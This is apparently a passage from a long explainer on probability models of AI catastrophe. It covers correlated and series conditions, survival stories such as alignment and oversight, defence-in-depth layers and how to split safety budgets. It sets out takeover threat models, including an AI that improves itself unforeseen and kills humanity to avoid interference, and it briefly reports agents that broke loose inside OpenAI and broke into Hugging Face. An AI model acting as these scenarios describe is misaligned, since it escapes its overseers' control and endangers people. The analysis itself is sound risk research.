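In the 2022 post, Soares raises the mirror-image objection to his own argument. He agrees that his conditions are correlated, mainly because they depend on humanity's general competence. If humanity can meet one condition, it can probably meet others, so survival is more likely than the product of the separate probabilities suggests.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose survival needs three conditions, each with a probability of 0.5. If they are independent, all three hold with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Now suppose that the world is competent with probability one half. In a competent world each condition holds with probability 0.9, and in an incompetent one with probability 0.1. Each still has an overall probability of 0.5, but the probability that all three hold is

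0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

Survival is almost three times as likely as before. If one condition holds, that is evidence that the world is competent, which raises the probability of the next condition from 0.5 to 0.82. Once two hold, the probability of the last rises to 0.89. Positive correlation helps any series system in this way because successes tend to occur together, but it harms a parallel system, where the danger is that failures occur together.

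| Number of conditions | All hold if independent | All hold with the shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.365 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.266 |
| 15 | 0.00003 | 0.103 |

Soares concludes that no list of problems, however long, can lower his estimate of survival below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. The table shows that this is true only if a competent world is almost certain to meet each condition. If the world has a 0.5 probability of being competent, and a competent world has a 0.9 probability of meeting each of fifteen conditions, the probability of survival is about 0.10. If the probability for each condition is 0.99, the probability of survival is 0.43.

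Soares's pessimism therefore depends much more on his opinion of humanity than on the number of conditions. His main evidence is the American response to COVID-19, in which the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. That is evidence of incompetence, but researchers also developed effective vaccines within a year. Such a mixed record makes a probability of ruin above 90 percent hard to justify.

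The shared factor also changes which improvements are worth most. If the three conditions were independent, guaranteeing one of them would double the probability of survival from 0.125 to 0.25. With the shared factor, the same guarantee would raise it only from 0.365 to 0.41, because the guaranteed condition would usually have failed in an incompetent world, where the other two usually fail as well. Raising the probability of a competent world from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase survival more, to 0.438, and an increase of about 6 percentage points would match the guarantee. General competence may be much harder to improve than any single condition, though, and the arithmetic doesn't account for the effort or money required.

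Soares doubted in 2022 that a shock would make humanity more competent. In his comments to Carlsmith, he had called COVID-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicted that governments would still fail to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith pointed to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters but greatly affected policy.

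In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the incident gave Soares hope, because it showed parts of his argument in public without any known lasting harm. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but that the company didn't give even a partial account until the end of July. The greater public attention is evidence of competence and the slow disclosure is evidence against it, so the episode does little to settle Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith.

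### Conditions that can replace one another

Soares concedes that doing well on some of his conditions can reduce the need for others. For instance, a good enough technical solution might make worldwide coordination or careful conduct by the developer unnecessary. Humanity might also avoid the alignment problem by first learning to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, though he thinks this is unlikely to save us.

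The concession matters more than Soares's brief mention of it would imply. If any two of the three conditions in the example were enough, the survival probability would be 0.5, with or without the shared factor. Allowing one failure therefore improves the odds more than the correlation does, and the odds are better still in models where one success is enough. However, some conditions cannot be replaced. A careful developer who cannot align an AGI gains time by waiting, but somebody must still find a solution before a less careful developer goes ahead.

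*AI doom is not only disjunctive* makes another criticism of the list, which is that its length proves little. Ten conditions that each have a 99 percent probability all hold about 90 percent of the time. Some of Soares's conditions also look close to certain. For example, people who work on alignment already have a place in AGI development, and a workable strategy for using AGI very probably exists if all the other conditions hold.

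The same essay instead treats AGI projects as the components in series. A project causes a catastrophe only if its AI has goals that give it reason to seek power, its developers fail to align it, it gains access to real-world resources, and it is powerful enough to take over. The essay's rough probabilities for these steps are 35, 25, 75 and 80 percent, each conditional on the steps before it, which gives a risk of about 5 percent for the first project. Humanity also has to survive every later project, which brings the total risk to about 25 percent. The priorities on this model include limiting the number of projects, which removes components from the series, and finding alignment methods that keep working as systems become more powerful.

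### The argument since 2025

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a later MIRI statement that Soares co-wrote, lists requirements for catastrophe instead of requirements for survival. It makes four main claims: AI can go far beyond human ability, superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and building such a system would be lethally dangerous. All four must be true for the danger it describes to exist. The statement also includes the premise that titotal had found missing, and it proposes an aggressive policy response.

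Critics have attacked the newer case by multiplying. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and divided its argument into five stages. He gave humanity these chances of escape, each conditional on the earlier escapes having failed:

- 10 percent that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents
- 70 percent that ordinary training produces an aligned AI
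- 70 percent that better alignment methods work
- 60 percent that humanity shuts the AI down after a near miss
- 20 percent that the AI is unable to defeat humanity

The probability of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused the reviewer of the multiple-stage fallacy. The reviewer had expected the charge and replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that people also err by failing to multiply when they should. Harms answered that someone can intend to condition on the earlier stages and still not update far enough.

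The numbers give some support to Harms. The reviewer gives better alignment methods a 70 percent chance of success even in worlds where ordinary training has failed. But alignment is hard in those worlds, which should make other methods less likely to succeed too. If the probability of failure were 60 percent instead of 30 percent at both alignment stages, the risk would be about 10 percent. Conditioning properly could therefore multiply the reviewer's estimate of the risk several times over, but would not by itself bring it near 90 percent.

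Harms also gives an example of the mirror image. Someone who assumes humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, merely because 99 percent sounds reasonable, will calculate a 63 percent chance of extinction over the century. But years of survival are correlated, as Soares's conditions are, because a world that has lived safely with superintelligence for decades has probably solved the problem.

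In October 2026 Soares said there was a more than 50 percent chance that humanity had less than ten years left, though he did not consider this outcome inevitable. Gioino reported that Soares compared his confidence to playing chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of losing but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate. This argument avoids the multiple-stage fallacy because it does not multiply probabilities together. It depends on somebody building a misaligned AI and on that AI outclassing humanity as thoroughly as Carlsen outclasses an ordinary player.

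## Four ways humanity might survive powerful AI

Soares lists conditions that must all hold if humanity is to survive. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways to survive instead, and any one of them would be enough. They begin with an argument that has two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

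If AI does not destroy humanity, at least one premise is false. The paper describes four "survival stories," two for each premise:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
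- **Oversight:** some extremely powerful AI has the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable it.

"Extremely powerful" here means capable of threatening humanity's survival. Destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people free in their private lives. The period covered is the next few thousand years.

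Humanity survives if any one of the four stories is true, so the stories form a parallel system. Cappelen and colleagues present them as a Swiss cheese model, a common picture of accident prevention. Each layer of safety is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only if it passes through a hole in every slice.

### Estimating the probability of destruction

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues take the stories in order and ask how likely each is to fail if the earlier ones have failed. Writing T for technical plateau, B for the ban, A for alignment and O for oversight, the probability of destruction is

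P(T fails) × P(B fails given T fails) × P(A fails given T and B fail) × P(O fails given T, B and A fail)

Bentham's Bulldog multiplied conditional probabilities in the same way to reach his 2.6 percent. The paper applies the formula to several imaginary forecasters, who give each story these chances of success if the earlier ones fail:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of destruction |
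|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Disagreements about the individual stories compound, so the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to their chances of survival, which are 34 and 99.99 percent and differ by a factor of about three.

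Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%." They reason that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 percent must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 percent to put the risk below 5 percent. Giving each of those two a 50 percent chance is enough to reach 75 percent. A forecaster who gave all four stories a 53 percent chance would put the risk just below 5 percent. Moderate optimism about each story is therefore compatible with a risk below 5 percent, and the conclusion depends on how serious the obstacles to each story are.

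The estimate also depends on whether the list of survival stories is complete. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a future with many superhuman AIs, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. This does not fit neatly into any of the four stories. Omitting ways to survive makes destruction look too likely, while omitting ways to be destroyed makes it look too unlikely. Dung therefore suggests treating an estimate based on survival stories as an upper bound on the probability of destruction, and one based on ways to be destroyed as a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong.

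In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's example as a fifth story but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to listing the reasons a friend might skip a party, since such a list usually includes the true reason. But superhuman AI is much less familiar than parties. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) shows that adding one missing story with a 50 percent chance would halve the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1 percent, and adding four such stories would reduce it to 0.4 percent.

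Grossi also gives a reason to think the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk is too low. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of the 50 percent chance of successful oversight comes from such methods, that chance falls to 25 percent when alignment fails, and the probability of destruction rises from 6.25 to 9.4 percent. The formula already requires this adjustment, since its figure for oversight assumes that alignment has failed, but a forecaster can easily forget it.

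### Obstacles to each story

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI will reach a technical plateau, partly because AI could speed up AI research, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. AI might also threaten humanity without exceeding human intelligence, for example if millions of human-level systems controlled weapons and much of the economy. A shortage of training data might delay progress for decades, but a plateau would have to last for thousands of years to protect humanity.

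A ban would be hard to achieve because governments do not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, and both they and AI companies have strong reasons to build it. They are also racing each other, and the winner gets much of the reward while everyone shares the risk.

In the minimal sense the story requires, an AI could be aligned without being good. One that was interested only in mathematics and left people alone would qualify. But developers would have little use for such a system and would build others. Companies will want AI workers that help them against their rivals, and AI systems may compete with people for resources and control. Rory Svarc objects in *Defending Alignment* that conflict need not end in destruction, since states have conflicting goals and seek power but seldom try to wipe each other out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter each other because they are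 comparably strong, whereas humans may not be able to deter a far more powerful AI.

Oversight would have to work for a very long time, and human supervisors, off switches and lie detectors for AI can all fail. If the annual risk were 0.1 percent and each year were independent, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 5 percent chance of lasting 3,000. Oversight is one component of a parallel system, but it is itself a series system in time because it has to work every year. The same is true of a ban. Correlation between years would improve these odds, as in Harms's example, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new AI abilities to sometimes exceed what existing safeguards can handle, creating new periods of danger.

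### Alternating levels

The ban shows how a parallel model can contain series systems. According to Cappelen and colleagues, it can happen only if decision-makers believe that AI is extremely dangerous, conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits, and manage to coordinate.

The paper also suggests several ways to meet the requirements: public reflection, persuasion by AI systems themselves, and accidents that serve as warnings. Any one of these could be enough, so they are in parallel. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, add a labor movement that forms in response to rapid job losses. The accident path has its own requirements: the accident must be big enough to alarm people without destroying them, AI must clearly have caused it, and there must be no easy technical fix.

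The levels therefore alternate:

- Humanity survives if any story is true (parallel).
- The ban story requires all three conditions (series).
- Any of several paths could bring those conditions about (parallel).
- The accident path requires an accident with all the right features (series).

Soares's list belongs at the second level, since most of its conditions are requirements of the alignment story.

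The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, doubts that reflection will lead to a ban. The precautionary principle is roughly that we should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. It might forbid AI development as a whole, but each step adds so little risk that the principle would allow it. Vredenburgh thinks accidents are a more promising path to a ban, but she sees a moral problem with relying on them. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be using the victims as a mere means. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they propose to use accidents that happen anyway, not to cause them.

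Even so, their argument implies that work on one story can harm another. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system bypasses the technology and destroys humanity. With the alignment fan's numbers, safety technology that raised the chance of successful oversight from 40 to 50 percent would reduce the total risk unless it cut the chance of a ban from 20 percent to below 4 percent. But if the technology prevented only small accidents and did nothing against later systems, any reduction in the chance of a ban would increase the total risk.

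Attempts at a ban have side effects too. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that even a temporary ban could give alignment research more time, although a ban led by workers might stop that research too. Grossi worries that a ban could fail after research funding has disappeared, because people would then have to control a powerful AI with outdated methods.

### Whether one story blocks every route

The model is parallel only if each story protects humanity from every route to destruction. Cappelen and colleagues explicitly define the technical plateau to meet this condition, with AI too weak to destroy humanity either by going rogue or by helping terrorists.

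Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau might still leave humanity in danger. She draws on the distinction in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) between decisive risks, which strike abruptly, and accumulative risks, which build up as many connected systems weaken. Her example of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis, where banks can run down their reserves for years without visible trouble until a shock brings many of them down together. Widespread use of fairly weak AI might make society fragile in the same way. There might also be no early accidents to prompt a ban, so she recommends testing the resilience of whole systems, as central banks do with stress tests.

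Cappelen and colleagues reply that if weak AI caused extinction over hundreds of years, it would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity, so this would not count as a technical plateau. This reply keeps the model consistent but makes a technical plateau harder to achieve, because a scientific barrier to superintelligence is no longer enough. The AI that can still be built must also be harmless in the long run.

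The same problem is more serious for alignment. An AI that does what its user wants could help a terrorist make a biological weapon or a small group seize power. Alignment in this sense protects against takeover by a misaligned AI but not against deliberate misuse. One can define alignment to include refusing such requests, but then the story has two requirements in series. Oversight has a similar gap if overseers look for AI systems with bad goals but ignore people with bad goals.

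A ban blocks more routes to catastrophe, since AI that nobody builds can't turn on people or be used by terrorists. But it doesn't protect fully if existing systems are already dangerous enough to misuse. Cappelen and colleagues also mention that leaders might ban further AI development to entrench their own authority, which would do little to stop a small group from holding power. The labor path could even increase misuse. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that mass unemployment might leave more skilled people willing to commit atrocities.

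A small calculation shows the effect on the estimates. Suppose the moderate optimist is right about all four stories, and that either plateau would block misuse as well as takeover. There is a 25 percent chance that both plateaus fail. In that case alignment or oversight prevents takeover with probability 0.75, but humanity also needs separate controls on misuse. If these work independently with probability 0.8, as in route B of the running example, the probability of destruction is

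0.25 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 0.10

This is higher than the original 6.25 percent, so a list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk only if every story covers every route. The priorities also change. In the original model, raising the chance of either a ban or alignment from 50 to 60 percent lowers the risk by 1.25 percentage points. With misuse included, the same increase lowers the risk by 2 points for a ban but only 1 point for alignment.

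### Several events, each with several sources

*Every point of intervention* (2025), an essay by the blogger TsviBT, describes a second alternating structure. If a disaster requires five independent events, each with a probability of 0.9, its probability is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. TsviBT warns against trusting this number, because of the multiple-stage fallacy, and instead considers how far people could lower the probability.

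Each event may have several possible sources. For instance, several funders might pay for the same research group, or several groups might reach the same goal. Some sources are easy to block and others are very hard to block, so people can often make an event somewhat less likely but can rarely prevent it.

The essay gives no figures for the sources, so suppose each event has an easy source with probability 0.5 and a stubborn one with probability 0.8. The event happens if either source does, so its probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Blocking the easy source lowers this to 0.8. Doing that for one event cuts the probability of disaster from 0.59 to 0.52. Doing it for all five cuts it to 0.33, so five modest efforts remove almost half of the risk without preventing any event outright.

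Spreading effort works better because some sources are stubborn. If people could lower a single event's probability by all 50 percentage points, from 0.9 to 0.4, the probability of disaster would fall further, to 0.26. This matches the rule that equal steps help most on the strongest part of a parallel system. But each event has only one easy source, so blocking easy sources can't bring any event down to 0.4.

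Preventing any one event is enough to avert disaster, but preventing an event requires blocking all of its sources. Events and sources therefore form a parallel system made of series systems, whereas routes and layers form a series system made of parallel ones. The two descriptions are interchangeable because each choice of one source per event is a route to disaster. With two sources for each of five events, there are 2⁵ = 32 routes. Blocking one easy source closes 16 of them. Blocking all five easy sources leaves only the route through the five stubborn ones, which has a probability of 0.8⁵ = 0.33.

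According to the essay, when disaster is fairly likely, equal cuts in the probabilities of the events are worth roughly the same. This is because the value of a cut equals the product of the other four probabilities, which must lie between 0.59 and 1 if the total probability of disaster is 0.59. The claim is weaker for people who think disaster is unlikely. If one event had a probability of 0.2 and the others 0.9, a cut in the unlikely event would be worth 4.5 times as much as an equal cut in any other.

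TsviBT thinks disaster is the default, so favors many kinds of work, including work on treaties, funders, students, academic norms and public opinion. One example is a person trying to interest the French government in the risk, although policy experts tend to think only the United States and China matter. TsviBT argues that such work is easily neglected because organizations specialize, come to think their own specialty is the important one, and copy each other's priorities. TsviBT recommends that capable newcomers consider starting something neglected before joining an existing effort.

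Correlation between events can also show where to intervene. If governments refuse to ban AGI research, researchers are probably less likely to stop voluntarily, perhaps because the danger doesn't feel real to either group. Changing that shared attitude might help more than working on each group separately.

The essay concedes that all this helps little with setting priorities, and that most plans do no good and many do harm. The case for variety is therefore a reason to consider neglected options, but each one still has to be worth the effort and resources it takes.

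### A test for any pair of measures

Two measures are in parallel if humanity avoids the catastrophe when only one of them works, whichever one it is. They are in series if humanity avoids it when both work but not when only one does.

| Measures | Enough if only the first works? | Enough if only the second works? | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and oversight, against takeover by a misaligned AI | Yes | Yes | Parallel |
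| Alignment and controls on misuse, against both takeover and misuse | No | No | Series |
| Stopping each of two funders, either of whom could pay for a dangerous project | No | No | Series |
| A ban and alignment, when controls on misuse have failed | Yes | No | The ban alone decides |

Whether two measures are in series or in parallel depends on the catastrophe and on the state of everything else. If the controls on misuse had held, the ban and alignment in the last row would have been in parallel. The test also assumes that the second measure works after the first has failed. For a parallel pair, the next question is how likely that is, because oversight that relies on aligned AI, for example, is of little use once alignment has failed.

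## Three defense layers against one extinction risk

Whether a safeguard works often depends on what has already gone wrong. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, build this dependence into a formula. They divide humanity's defenses into three layers, which a danger must get past in order:

- Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening at all.
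- Response stops a catastrophe from becoming a global one.
- Resilience keeps humanity from dying out after a global catastrophe, whether immediately or because the survivors never recover.

Any one of these layers can save humanity, so they form a parallel system. Each is a category of safeguards, and the boundaries between them are loose. For example, the response layer includes preparations that people make before a catastrophe begins. The paper covers only extinction, so it leaves out other permanent losses, such as a future in which AI rules people without killing them.

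### The formula

For a given risk and period, the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Given a catastrophe, g is the probability that it gets past response and becomes global. Given a global catastrophe, e is the probability that it gets past resilience.

Because g and e are conditional, the formula is exact even if the layers do not fail independently, as long as each number applies to the situation in which that layer would have to work.

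This condition is easy to miss. Suppose c is 0.1, response fails in half of the catastrophes that get past prevention (g = 0.5), and e is 0.2. The probability of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01. An analyst who estimated g from drills in which response failed one time in ten would use 0.1 instead and get 0.002. Drills include many problems that prevention would have stopped, and the ones that get past it are probably harder to handle.

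### How an AI could get past each layer

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system improves itself rapidly in a way nobody foresaw, perhaps by gathering its own training data through sensors or simulations. It then kills humanity to stop people from interfering with its objectives.

Prevention fails against this system because people can't avoid a danger they don't recognize, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an unseen risk. Response fails because a single improvement to an algorithm makes the system globally dangerous, which leaves few chances to intervene. An epidemic, by contrast, usually grows through many smaller steps, and people can try to slow it at each one.

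Resilience is weaker against this AI because it is trying to leave no survivors. An epidemic might never reach an isolated community or the crew of a submarine, but an AI could search for survivors and anticipate their plans. The paper mentions permanently staffed underground refuges as one possible defense.

The danger of extinction from AI is no longer unseen. Hundreds of AI researchers have signed a statement, mentioned in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, that ranks it with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. By the paper's definitions, a danger that its creators foresee but do not intend is an accident risk. The recommended defenses against accidents include fail-safe designs, legal safety standards and insurance, and sometimes giving up a technology altogether. Recognizing the danger makes these defenses possible but doesn't ensure that anyone will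 adopt them.

Experts disagree about how much protection resilience offers. Michael Vermeer, the RAND Corporation scientist who wrote the Scientific American article, argues that killing every human would be hard even for an AI. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the RAND researchers thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause extinction and saw pandemics as a bigger threat.

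Vermeer is in effect arguing that e in the formula is small. But an AI that had already defeated prevention and response would probably be unusually capable, and it could try again if its first method left survivors. A small e also wouldn't stop an AI from taking power and leaving people alive. In route A of the running example, takeover by a misaligned AI, scattered survivors would not return control to humanity.

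The three layers also fit a gradual loss of control less well, because such a loss may have no clear starting point. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026), one expert thinks AI could cause extinction either gradually like this or quickly, through a rogue system.

### Counting halvings

Halving c, g or e halves the probability of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing how many times the available money could halve each probability, instead of how many percentage points it could remove.

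Lowering g from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces p from 0.01 to 0.005, and so does lowering c from 0.1 to 0.05, so the better choice is whichever takes fewer resources. The change to g is 25 percentage points, while the change to c is only 5. Lowering g by only 5 points would reduce p to 0.009. This agrees with the Birnbaum importance result that an equal absolute improvement reduces risk most when made to the strongest layer of a parallel system.

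A probability close to 100 percent may be especially hard to halve. The paper's example is a large asteroid, which would affect the whole planet almost at once, so g is close to 1. Halving g would require a way to contain half of such impacts, and it is unclear what could do that. The paper recommends spending on finding and deflecting asteroids (prevention) and on securing food production (resilience).

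But elsewhere the paper says that preparing to limit the damage is particularly important for asteroids, and it counts this preparation as part of response. So the advice is best understood as a warning against emergency measures that could only begin after the impact.

A layer with a high failure probability may still be easy to improve. The probability may be high because hardly anyone has worked on the layer, in which case the first halving could take little effort. A commenter on a forum post about the paper by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues said that people who study existential risk neglect response and resilience relative to prevention. Current spending may exaggerate this gap, since governments would probably spend heavily on response once a catastrophe began.

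Halving one probability halves p only if the other two stay the same. Suppose clumsy AIs and capable AIs each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the two catastrophes never occur together. Response fails to contain 20 percent of the catastrophes caused by clumsy AIs and 80 percent of those caused by capable AIs. Then c is 0.10 and g is 0.5, so the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.05. If a new test stops every clumsy AI, c halves, but g rises to 0.8 because only capable AIs get through. The chance of a global catastrophe falls to 0.04, a reduction of 20 percent instead of 50.

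### How returns determine the best split

The best way to divide a budget among layers depends on how their failure probabilities fall as spending rises. Suppose one layer fails with probability 0.4, a second fails with probability 0.2 when the first has failed, and improving one doesn't affect the other. A danger gets past both with probability 0.08.

Suppose first that money buys fixed absolute reductions, and that the budget can remove a total of 0.15 from the two probabilities.

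| Cut to the 0.4 layer | Cut to the 0.2 layer | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.020 |
| 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.325 × 0.125 = 0.041 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.050 |

Spending everything on the stronger layer is best. However we divide the money, the two failure probabilities add up to 0.45, and we want their product to be as small as possible. For a fixed sum, the product is largest when the factors are equal, so we should make them as unequal as possible. When dividing money among existential risks, we want a large product instead, so equalizing the factors is best.

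The same reasoning works when a dollar has different effects on the two layers. Let qᵢ be the failure probability of layer i, bᵢ the reduction per dollar, and vᵢ the amount spent. The probability that both layers fail is

F = (q₁ − b₁v₁)(q₂ − b₂v₂) = b₁b₂(d₁ − v₁)(d₂ − v₂)

where dᵢ = qᵢ/bᵢ is the cost of making layer i perfect at the present rate of return. The last two factors again have a fixed sum. If the budget is too small to perfect either layer, all of it should go to the one that would cost less to perfect.

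Now suppose that money buys fixed proportional reductions, and that each halving of the failure probability costs $10 million for the 0.4 layer and $15 million for the 0.2 layer. Spending $30 million on the 0.4 layer would buy three halvings and reduce the probability that both layers fail from 0.08 to 0.01. Spending it all on the 0.2 layer would buy two halvings and leave 0.02, and an even split would leave about 0.014. The whole budget should go to the layer with the cheaper halvings, whatever the initial failure probabilities. If halvings cost the same for both layers, every split is equally good.

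Spreading money across layers becomes worthwhile when each further halving of a layer's failure probability costs more than the one before. Suppose successive halvings cost $10 million, $20 million and $40 million for the 0.4 layer, and $15 million, $30 million and $60 million for the 0.2 layer. The best plan is to buy the cheapest remaining halving each time.

| Budget | Halvings of the 0.4 layer | Halvings of the 0.2 layer | Probability that both fail |
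|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| $25 million | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| $45 million | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| $75 million | 2 | 2 | 0.005 |

The smallest budget in the table should go entirely to one layer, while the larger ones should be split between both. Spending all $75 million on the 0.4 layer would buy only three halvings and leave twice the risk.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently large budget should fund all three layers if each has a decent chance of stopping the risk, because once the cheapest opportunities in one layer run out, another layer becomes the better investment. A small budget may be spent before that happens.

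Their argument for spreading the money requires a stronger form of diminishing returns than the term usually implies. With fixed proportional reductions, the first $10 million removes 20 percentage points from the 0.4 layer and the next $10 million removes only 10, but concentrating the money is still best. Spreading it is best only if each further halving of the same layer costs more than the last.

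Real safeguards also come in whole units. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) models a buyer who chooses among protections, each of which has a price and multiplies the probability of loss by some factor. The buyer wants the smallest product of these factors that the budget allows. Buying the cheapest halvings of risk first can then leave more risk than necessary. Suppose the budget is $10, one protection costs $6 and divides the risk by four, and two others cost $5 each and divide it by three. The first offers the most halvings per dollar, but buying it leaves too little for either of the others, which together would divide the risk by nine.

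### A few strong layers or many weak ones

A budget can also pay for more safeguards within a layer. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) studies whether to buy a few strong defenses or many weak ones. In its model, the price of a defense rises as its failure probability falls toward that of the best available defense.

If more spending can bring a defense as close to perfect as desired, a defense that fails with probability p costs A/p, where A is a constant. A budget of 10A then buys one defense that fails 10 percent of the time, two that each fail 20 percent of the time, or four that each fail 40 percent of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that all the defenses fail is 10 percent, 4 percent and 2.6 percent respectively. Splitting the same budget further raises that chance. Nine defenses that each fail 90 percent of the time would all fail 39 percent of the time.

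With this price curve, the best failure probability for each defense is 1/e, or about 37 percent. A larger budget should be spent on more defenses of that quality, not better ones. The exact figure depends on the price curve, which nobody knows for safeguards against AI.

Overlap between defenses favors having fewer, stronger ones. Lohn represents this overlap with a factor that multiplies the chance of total failure once for each defense after the first. If the factor is 1.5, the chance of total failure rises from 2.6 to 8.6 percent for the four weaker defenses, but only from 4 to 6 percent for the two stronger ones.

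### Layers that affect each other

The calculations so far assume that spending on one layer leaves the others unchanged. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not modeled interactions between layers. They give the example of travel restrictions during a pandemic, which are part of the response but might slow research on a treatment that would help humanity survive.

A strong enough interaction can make any spending on a layer harmful. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a defender who divides a budget between preventing attacks and detecting them. In this model, detection has the side effect of increasing the risk of extreme losses. Once attackers are capable enough, any spending on detection raises the total risk, so the whole budget should go to prevention. The stronger the side effect, the lower the attacker capability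 at which this happens.

That result shows that diminishing returns within each layer are not enough to justify funding every layer. It comes from one model of the financial system, however, and does not show that detecting dangerous AI would backfire.

### Extinction probability or expected deaths

In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, Grilo (2024) doubts that minimizing the probability of extinction is the right goal. He would judge projects by the expected value of the lives they save, including effects on the distant future. He predicts that this would favor prevention over response, and response over resilience.

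The case is simplest if we count only the deaths of people alive today. Suppose c is 0.2, g is 0.1 and e is 0.05. Suppose also that a catastrophe kills 10 million people if it stays local, 2 billion if it becomes global, and 8 billion if it causes extinction. Expected deaths are then about 48 million.

| Probability halved | Probability of extinction | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| c (prevention) | 0.1% to 0.05% | 23.9 million |
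| g (response) | 0.1% to 0.05% | 22.9 million |
| e (resilience) | 0.1% to 0.05% | 3.0 million |

Better prevention avoids deaths in catastrophes of every size, while better resilience avoids only the additional deaths that extinction would cause. At equal cost, halving the probability that an earlier layer fails therefore always avoids at least as many deaths as halving the probability that a later one fails.

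The advantage nearly disappears for someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the deaths of 8 billion people because it also prevents all future generations. If extinction counts as a thousand times worse than in the table, the values of the three halvings are within about 1 percent of each other. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much the future matters.

Grilo tries to include the future. He assumes that the value of saving a life is proportional to the ratio of the population before a catastrophe to the population after it, and that the probability of larger ratios falls according to a power law. He fits the power law to the estimates of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. He calculates that the expected value of saving a life, per unit of the ratio, is 35 percent as high when a thousandth of humanity survives as it is in normal times.

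This comparison is misleading because it measures value per unit of the ratio. Ratios from 1 to 2 cover every catastrophe that kills up to half of humanity, while ratios from 1,000 to 1,001 cover almost none. If we instead group catastrophes by factors of ten, the result reverses. Under Grilo's assumptions, saving a life in catastrophes with ratios between 1,000 and 10,000 contributes about 350 times as much expected value as saving one in those with ratios between 1 and 10.

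In the comments on Grilo's post, Cotton-Barratt objected that the power law makes extinction practically impossible by assumption. He argued that a new technology might cause much larger disasters than the pattern of smaller ones suggests. But he agreed that society should put more weight on response, and especially prevention, than the paper's analysis alone implies, because those layers also protect things other than humanity's survival.

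### Several risks and shared weaknesses

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not work out how to divide money among different risks, but they suggest giving each risk its own c, g and e and making assumptions about how spending lowers each probability.

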